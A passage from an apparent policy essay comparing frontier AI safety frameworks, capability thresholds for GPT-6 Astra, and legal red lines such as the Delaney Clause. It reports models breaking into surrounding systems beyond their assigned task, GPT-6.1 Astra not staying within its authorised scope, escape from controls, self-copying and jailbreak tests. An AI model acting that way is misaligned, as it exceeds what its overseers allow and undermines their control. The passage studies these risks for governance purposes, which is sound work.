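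OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. For each domain, OpenAI describes how AI could lead to severe harm (a threat model) and defines two levels of capability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and a model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger.

| Domain | High | Critical | Safeguards for High |
|---|---|---|---|
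| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help | Against theft and misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Removes the bottlenecks that limit today's attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on such systems | Against theft, misuse and the model's own misbehaviour |
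| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would | Automates AI research fully, or makes it five times faster for several months | Against theft |

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached the level. It can then ask outside experts to investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, judges all the evidence and recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide.

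Tests can miss abilities that users discover later, so OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound and builds in a margin. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous questions and gives it the best available tools.

OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well, even if the company never plans to release it.

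In this process, the company checks each domain against a separate threshold, so it does not have to compare domains. Excellent protection against biological misuse therefore cannot make up for weak protection against cyberattacks. This resembles the default suggested earlier, in which a supervisor enforces every domain's requirement in full and gives no diversification credit.

The EU's code of practice builds on the same idea. For each systemic risk, a developer has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It also has to allow a safety margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer must separately judge the overall risk, and the tiers do not help with that.

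### The frameworks in use

OpenAI has used the 2025 version of its framework for its most important decisions since that year. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of a separate document, published in May 2026, that explains how the company's practices fit Californian and EU rules. In August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

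The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy matched each capability level with a package of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The policy's main parts are now a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports with external review, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still tests new models against capability thresholds.

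Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, adds "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. They sit below the "critical capability levels" that earlier versions centred on, which trigger the strictest measures. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the new levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant. DeepMind also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside governments.

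### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical in any domain.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one. The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

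Experts then gave Astra a browser and the core of an operating system to attack. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

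Irregular, the testing company involved in several of the 2026 incidents, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category.

OpenAI's threshold requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". A strict reader could argue that one browser and one operating system were not enough, and that Irregular's results suggested the threshold had not been met. OpenAI's decision therefore depended on judgement as well as measurement. It chose the more cautious reading, which is sensible because tests tend to underestimate ability.

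Under the framework, OpenAI has to halt development of a model rated Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It had no such standard when it published the rule in 2025. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It paused only the work that did not meet new security controls.

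OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and found its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted its largest paused training run four days earlier. The company thus formally rated Astra Critical only when it believed it had adequate safeguards, so the rule to halt development never applied in full. A stricter rule would apply as soon as a company could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

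The safeguards included training Astra to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its reasoning and actions, and limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on its other safeguards to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. It did not publish what probability of severe harm it would accept, so outsiders can't check whether 91.5% is enough.

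In November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical and offered it only to vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

### Two verdicts in biology

Astra's biological rating depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. The company used four tests for the High level and based its thresholds on the scores of human experts.

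| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed two thresholds on its actual answers and three when refusals counted as correct. OpenAI uses the higher count because a model may be able to answer correctly even when it refuses. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution, while noting that laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

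For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction and design, and Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them. Its closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.6. That score measures how well the model ranks variants of a virus shell, and nobody knows how much the danger rises with each extra point, so the result doesn't mean that the model is 88% of the way to a dangerous ability. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and it set three of the four partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

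Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, which it released the same month. It treats the model as having reached its CB-1 threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. Both companies have placed leading models between two biological thresholds, where they need safeguards against novices but not the stronger ones meant for experts seeking new weapons. Treating a model as having reached a threshold without waiting for proof is important because a company that waits may discover a dangerous ability only after somebody has used it.

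A threshold applies to what a model can do, but risk also depends on who can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain biological and cyber tasks. The two forms have the same underlying abilities, so they would cross the same thresholds but could create very different amounts of risk.

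Companies can also judge a model's risk by comparing it with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This resembles the dominance argument in the code of practice, but it is weaker if the comparison is only overall, because a model could be less capable on average but more capable in one dangerous area.

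### Are the thresholds equally strict?

Koessler and colleagues argue that without a shared unit, thresholds in different domains may allow different levels of risk. A company would then spend too much on safety in one domain and too little in another.

Suppose the example developer's biologists set their threshold at a level of ability they expect to cause half a death a year, and its cyber specialists set theirs at a level they expect to cause $25 million of damage a year. If a death counts as $5 million to $15 million, the biological threshold allows harm worth $2.5 million to $7.5 million a year, and the cyber threshold allows roughly three to ten times as much.

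The developer's model causes one expected death and $20 million of expected damage a year, so it crosses only the biological threshold. The developer must buy the biological safeguard described earlier, which costs $8 million and averts half a death. It doesn't have to buy the cyber safeguard, which costs the same and averts $10 million of damage. If a death is valued at between $5 million and $15 million, the required safeguard averts less harm than the optional one.

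But someone who values a death at more than $20 million would think the developer had bought the right safeguard. To show that spending is misallocated, a critic therefore needs an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, which the thresholds were designed to avoid. Without one, the critic usually cannot prove that two thresholds are unequally strict, and the developer cannot prove that they are equally strict.

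OpenAI applies one definition of severe harm to every domain, but the harms it describes still differ greatly in size. It expects that a Critical biological ability could cause millions of deaths, while one of its scenarios for Astra is an intrusion into the financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". At $5 million per death, a million deaths would count as $5 trillion, a thousand times as much as a $5 billion intrusion. The two abilities would carry equal expected harm only if the intrusion were a thousand times as likely as the biological attack. That is possible, since criminals attack banks constantly and biological attacks are rare, but OpenAI has not published the estimates needed to check.

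The usual reply is that capabilities can be measured more reliably than risk. A company can give a model 322 virology questions and compare its answers with those of 36 virologists. To estimate the risk, it would also have to know how many people want to release a virus, how many of them would use its model, and how many of those would fail even with its help.

The reply is right about the test scores but less convincing about the thresholds, because Astra's results show how much judgement goes into turning a score into a rating. Two of the four tests for High biological ability may no longer distinguish between strong models, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. Training the model to refuse more often changed one score so much that the result depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Even accurate measurements of two abilities would not make their thresholds equally strict.

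Koessler and colleagues would accept much of this, since they want rough risk estimates to help set the thresholds. A company could ask each team how much yearly harm it expects from a model just below its threshold, and publish the answers as ranges. It could then compare the domains using a range of reasonable values for a death, without needing agreement on a single value. If the ranges of harm overlapped at every value, the company could leave the thresholds alone. If one domain allowed a hundred times as much harm as another at every value, the company should change one of the thresholds, even if its estimates were only accurate to within a factor of ten.

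### Risk that builds up below the thresholds

A model below every threshold can still add a lot of risk. Suppose 20 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of an attack is then 1 in 5,000. A company might set its threshold at a tenfold increase in each person's chance of success. A model that caused a fivefold increase would need no special safeguards, although it would raise the yearly chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000.

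If the company gave that model away and ten times as many people tried, the chance would be about 1 in 100. The threshold would still not apply, because the model's ability would not have changed. When OpenAI makes a major change to how people can use a model, such as releasing the weights, it does reassess whether the model has reached a threshold, but wider use alone may not change the answer.

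OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. This excludes gradual harms, such as a slow loss of trust in elections, however large they become. In 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. It also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks in the same way as the others, partly because it could not fully study them without classified information. A risk can therefore lack a threshold because it is slow or hard to test, not only because it is small.

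Risk can also build up across companies if each compares its model with those already on sale, the shifting baseline that Ziosi and colleagues warn about. OpenAI guards against this in biology by comparing the help its model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, so a competitor's release doesn't make OpenAI's model look safer.

But OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but standards could still fall slowly across the industry if each company stayed only slightly stricter than the least careful one.

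### Abilities that combine

Separate tests can also miss dangers that depend on abilities in two domains. Suppose an attack requires two steps, one biological and one that involves breaking into a computer system, and an attacker without AI has a 1% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing both is 1 in 10,000. A model that makes each step five times as likely to succeed would raise this to 25 in 10,000. If the threshold in each domain were a tenfold increase, the model would cross neither, even though it made the whole attack 25 times as likely to succeed.

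OpenAI's framework covers one such combination. A model that was good at hacking and could act for long periods without direction might escape OpenAI's controls, which would undermine the company's protections against every other risk. OpenAI therefore has to report on its safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour if the model reaches High in any tracked domain. For Astra, OpenAI considered attacks that nobody had requested and built tests to see whether the model would break into surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Astra never did so in these tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of them.

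OpenAI also studies whether a model could survive, copy itself and gather resources without using abilities that belong to a tracked domain. Excluding those abilities avoids counting them twice, but a model that could spread only by combining moderate hacking skills with moderate research skills might not meet the definition of any category.

A company could test combinations directly by giving a model tasks that need several abilities at once. This requires more scenarios but no common unit of harm. However, each new domain has to be paired with every existing one, and many pairs would need their own experts.

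### Incentives between thresholds

In 2025, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels from its framework because they had played no practical part in its safety work. This simplified the framework but left no formal duties below High. Between High and Critical, the required standard stays the same as the danger grows, and, as with fee tiers, a developer gets no credit for exceeding it.

Crossing a capability threshold can delay a release, which gives a company good reason to prepare safeguards early, but also a reason to test less thoroughly or interpret a borderline result generously. Counting refusals as correct answers removes one easy way to stay below a threshold. It would also help if companies published the score that marks each threshold. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research. OpenAI reported this result as below its indicative threshold for High in self-improvement,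 but did not state the threshold beside it.

Adding levels would make the steps smaller. Google DeepMind's tracked levels do this, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another approach, in which a model needs one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before outside customers can use it. These reviews create more points at which weak safeguards can delay a model, but they don't reward a company for halving a risk that has already passed review.

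### Twelve company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 company policies. All assign responsibility for carrying out the policy and explain how the company will update it, but only nine address how often to test models. Eight include conditions for halting development plans. Seven deal with drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. This matters because a company that tests carelessly will report lower abilities for the same model than one that tests carefully.

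*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study mentioned earlier, graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have closed much of the gap by adopting practices their competitors already used.

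One of the most common failings was the lack of a numerical risk tolerance, such as a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Companies also generally failed to specify the capability level at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for risks they had not thought of.

The grades depend on the researchers' choice of criteria, and combining the 65 grades into one percentage requires weights, as in any multi-criteria analysis. A low score doesn't show that a company's models are dangerous, since the study graded published documents and a company may do more than it publishes. This objection applies less to the finding on risk tolerance, because outsiders can hold a company to its tolerance only if they can see it.

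Companies have a reasonable excuse for leaving out a numerical risk tolerance. They can't yet estimate the risk well enough to show that they meet one, and a limit that nobody can check might give false reassurance. But a tolerance would help in setting thresholds even if it never blocked a release. If a company had to write down the yearly chance of 1,000 deaths that it would accept from biological misuse, and the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack, readers could see how strict it meant to be in each domain and argue about whether the two were consistent. The EU's code doesn't require this comparison, because only capability tiers have to be measurable and developers can describe the risk itself in words.

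## Fixed red lines

A red line prohibits something whatever its benefits, whereas a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold may continue after adding safeguards. A regulator needs no scale of loss to set a red line, because it never has to weigh the prohibited thing against anything else.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Raman and colleagues likewise call intolerable risks "absolute" and say no benefit would justify accepting them.

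A regulator can draw the line in three places.

| Line drawn on | Example | When a breach becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| An act | Letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons | When somebody does it |
| A capability | Building a system that can copy itself without permission | When a test reveals the ability |
| An outcome | An AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people | After the deaths |

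Lines on acts are the easiest to obey, because people usually know what they are doing and can stop. A line on a capability takes effect earlier, but it also forbids models that would never misuse the capability, and tests may fail to detect it. A line on an outcome is closest to what people fear, but applying it before the harm happens requires estimating how likely the outcome is.

### Rules against standards

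In law, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court settles the content of a standard afterwards.

A precise rule costs more to write than a vague standard but less to apply. Suppose a regulator spends $5 million on research to write a rule that then costs $50,000 per case to apply, while a standard would cost $300,000 per case in lawyers and experts. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 20 cases. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and much the same each time, while standards are better for conduct that is rare and varied.

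On cost alone, this favours standards over rules for the most advanced AI models, because companies release only a few each year and each differs from the last. A rule might also be out of date before the twentieth case arose.

A bright line also lets a company check whether it complies before it spends heavily on training a model, instead of guessing how a court will read "reasonable care". A judgement after the event comes too late if the event is irreversible. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines and liability cannot deter behaviour that leads to a permanent loss of human control.

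A rule fits some cases badly. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour forbids driving 60 on an empty road at noon and allows 55 in fog. Lawmakers can make a rule fit better by adding detail, and Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question from when the law's content is decided. A ban on self-copying systems that exempts tests on isolated computers is more complex than a plain ban, but it is still a rule.

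### Any chance above zero

The example developer has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of contributing to a biological attack. Safeguards can halve that chance repeatedly but never bring it to zero. If a regulator forbids any chance of an attack, the developer has to close, and so do microbiology courses and companies that sell laboratory equipment.

The regulator could instead tolerate a chance of, say, 1 in a million. The red line would then be a risk threshold, like the upper limit in ALARP, and the developer would have to estimate a probability that nobody can estimate well. The threshold can still be absolute in the sense that the developer cannot justify a breach by pointing to the model's benefits.

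*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises a further difficulty with tolerated chances. In its example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody is sure whether he is innocent or trying to murder them. Suppose morality absolutely forbids killing an innocent person but permits killing someone who is attempting murder. If any chance of innocence rules out shooting, the ten must die even when the skier is almost certainly trying to murder them.

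Suppose shooting a skier is allowed when the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%. A second skier threatens a different group of ten, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is about 7.8%, so the same principle forbids shooting both.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), published in the same journal, defends the threshold by appealing to individuals. On this view, the prohibition exists to protect each person, and the first skier's chance of being killed while innocent doesn't rise when somebody shoots the second. Neither skier has a stronger complaint about the two shots together than about the one aimed at him, so the 5% threshold applies to each person separately and the chances should not be added together.

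Judging each risk separately makes sense for two skiers, who each bear only their own risk, but less sense for AI releases, which put the same people at risk each time. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1-in-5,000 chance of catastrophe per release, and a developer releases ten models at 1 in 10,000 each. Every release passes, but together they carry a chance of about 1 in 1,000, and each person's danger grows with every release. The regulator therefore has to decide which releases to count together, as it would for a frequency limit.

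Putting the burden of proof on developers also brings probability back in. The OECD article calls for developers to demonstrate "with high confidence" that their systems will not cross a line, and compares this with nuclear operators, who must prove that failures are extremely unlikely. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, suggests evidence such as "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". A guarantee short of a proof allows some chance of failure, so someone has to decide how high a chance is acceptable.

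The OECD article concedes that developers of today's language models probably cannot give such assurance, and says that those who fail must redesign their systems. This position is consistent, but it extends a ban on one behaviour to most of the current technology.

### The Delaney Clause

American food law tried a limit of zero in 1958, when Congress decided that no food additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals. The provision is named after James Delaney, the congressman who proposed it. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the leading court ruling on the provision, it arose after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Scientists told Congress that they could not determine a safe level for any carcinogen, and Delaney wanted the door "slammed shut and locked".

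The line was a reasonable response to ignorance, and at first it excluded little because scientists knew of few carcinogens. According to Michigan State University's *Food & Ingredient Safety* (2021), chemists measured substances in parts per thousand or per million in 1958 and can now measure parts per trillion. Better instruments made the rule stricter without Congress changing its wording.

In 1988 the EPA found that four pesticides it had allowed in processed foods caused cancer. It kept them on the market because it judged the risk negligible. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), the EPA considered a risk negligible if 70 years of exposure gave a person no more than a one-in-a-million chance of cancer. If all of the roughly 250 million Americans at the time had faced that maximum risk from one pesticide, it would have caused about 250 cancers over 70 years, or fewer than four a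 year.

The Ninth Circuit ruled in July 1992 that the size of the risk made no difference. Once the EPA had found that a substance caused cancer, it had no discretion, and only Congress could change the law. The Supreme Court let the decision stand.

The EPA had also argued that the ban could increase danger. A farmer who gave up a forbidden pesticide might have switched to a more carcinogenic one that was still allowed. The clause covered a pesticide only if processing concentrated it above the level allowed in the raw crop, as happens when grapes are dried. EWG's *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, from a group that campaigned on pesticides, estimates that the clause applied to perhaps 80 of 8,000 uses of pesticides on food. Most of the others faced a test that weighed health against farmers' profits.

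Congress removed pesticides from the Delaney Clause in 1996. EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* gives the new test as "a reasonable certainty of no harm" for both raw and processed food. In Kaplow's terms, Congress replaced a rule with a standard and left the EPA to decide what counts as reasonable.

The clause still governs other additives and food colourings. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Red No. 3 Ban* reports that in January 2025 the FDA withdrew permission for the dye because it had caused thyroid tumours in rats, although the agency thought the tumours "of limited relevance to humans". The clause allows no discretion, but it did not keep the dye out of food until the FDA enforced it. The agency had stopped allowing the dye in cosmetics in 1990 because of tumours in rats, yet left it in food for another 35 years, until it answered a petition filed in 2022.

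An AI rule against "any measurable help" with biological weapons could tighten in the same way, without anybody deciding that it should, because better tests would detect smaller amounts of help. Companies would also have a reason to test less carefully. Raman and colleagues want evaluators to look for small effects, such as a 10% gain in accuracy, without treating every detectable effect as intolerable. They draw the line for chemical and biological weapons at a model that is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and technical manuals.

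### Red lines for AI so far

The strongest existing red lines are in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans practices such as social scoring and subliminal manipulation. The bans have applied since February 2025. A 2026 amendment, the Omnibus, adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Some of these lines are not absolute. The ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm has resulted or is reasonably likely, so a court has to judge both severity and probability. The ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places has exceptions, including searching for kidnap victims and preventing a terrorist attack. Before using an exception, the police must consider how serious and how likely the harm would be without the system and how using it would affect people's rights, so they have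 to weigh different kinds of harm against each other.

Article 5 bans practices but does not limit what a model can do, so a model that could help design a virus would not violate it.

Berkeley's recommendations (Raman and colleagues) cover capabilities but do not draw red lines for outcomes. They offer thresholds for others to adapt, each placed well before the point that people want to avoid. If self-replication is the red line, for example, the threshold should come several levels earlier. They also suggest an earlier line for biological and chemical weapons than for cyberattacks, because vaccines and protective equipment take longer to supply than software patches. That is a reason to treat the two domains differently without converting deaths into dollars. But much of the wording, such as "substantially" and "significantly", makes these thresholds standards, so two careful evaluators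 could disagree about whether a model had crossed one.

The Global Call aims at an international agreement. It began in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. The campaign endorses no particular list and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its organisers report that six dangers came up independently at every one of their workshops:

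- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

Governments looked very unlikely to meet the deadline. The campaign had hoped that states would endorse initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and then start treaty negotiations, or at least invite them, by December. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for international red lines (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November did not aim for a treaty or binding rules (Mediafax, *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*). At the end of the summit, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks (Xinhua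 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*).

Goldberg writes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that one obstacle is disagreement among governments, which agree that AI is dangerous but differ sharply about why. Richer and poorer countries are particularly divided. Negotiations on autonomous weapons, which the UN has discussed since 2013, also recently suffered a setback.

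### Whether the lines hold

A red line influences other people only if they expect whoever set it to keep it even when that requires a large sacrifice. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for the change is that if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones will take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But a promise that lapses when rivals catch up is not a red line by the definition used here, because it stops binding the company when keeping it would mean falling behind. Competitors who might have paused in return also now have less reason to.

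Anthropic kept other red lines at about the same time. According to the Global Call, in early 2026 the company had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War and would not give up the terms that limited domestic mass surveillance and weapons that act without human control. Those lines concern acts, so the company could keep them by refusing. To keep a pledge to pause, it would have to judge whether its safeguards are adequate and then stop its main business for an unknown time.

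In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence that a company will give up revenue for safety. However, no fixed line, such as a published number of breaches, required the decision, so outsiders cannot tell what result would allow a release, or whether OpenAI would decide the same way if a competitor were about to launch a similar model. The Global Call cites OpenAI's rule on halting development of Critical models as a red line already in operation, but that rule never applied in full to GPT-6 Astra.

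A red line in law is more credible than a company's promise because it is harder to change, but this also makes it harder to correct if it turns out to be in the wrong place. When the EPA tried to soften the Delaney Clause, a court ruled that only Congress could do so, and Congress took four more years to act. Anthropic, by contrast, could change its pledge by publishing a new version of its own policy.

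### Short of the line, and between two lines

Red lines are most useful for harms that no unit can measure. Nobody can say how much harm an average agent incident causes, but a regulator can forbid developers to release agents that copy themselves to outside servers. People can also agree on a prohibition for different reasons, such as fear of a catastrophe or an objection to machines acting without permission, without settling how bad the act is in dollars or deaths.

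A red line does not affect anything on the permitted side of it. If none of the example developer's 40 yearly incidents involves self-copying, the developer complies fully, and it would still comply with 400 such incidents. The prohibition gives it no reason to reduce the number, and does not help it decide whether to spend $8 million on doing so or on biological safeguards. Raman and colleagues accept that below the intolerable level regulators must give guidance on weighing risks against benefits, which again requires comparison.

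Red lines can also conflict. The Global Call's examples include bans on mass surveillance and on deploying systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction. A developer might have to read every user's conversations to be confident of obeying the second ban, and doing so could break the first.

By releasing nothing, a developer can always obey two red lines that forbid only its own acts. This does not work when a line requires somebody to prevent an outcome. For example, a government that must prevent biological attacks and never conduct mass surveillance may be unable to meet both requirements, because other people's models already exist.

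The government could rank the red lines on surveillance and deaths without a common unit, but the lower-ranked line would no longer be absolute, because it could be crossed when the two conflict. If the government instead allows a small chance of breaching each line, it has to decide how much extra risk of crossing one it will accept for a given reduction in the risk of crossing the other, which sets an exchange rate between surveillance and deaths.
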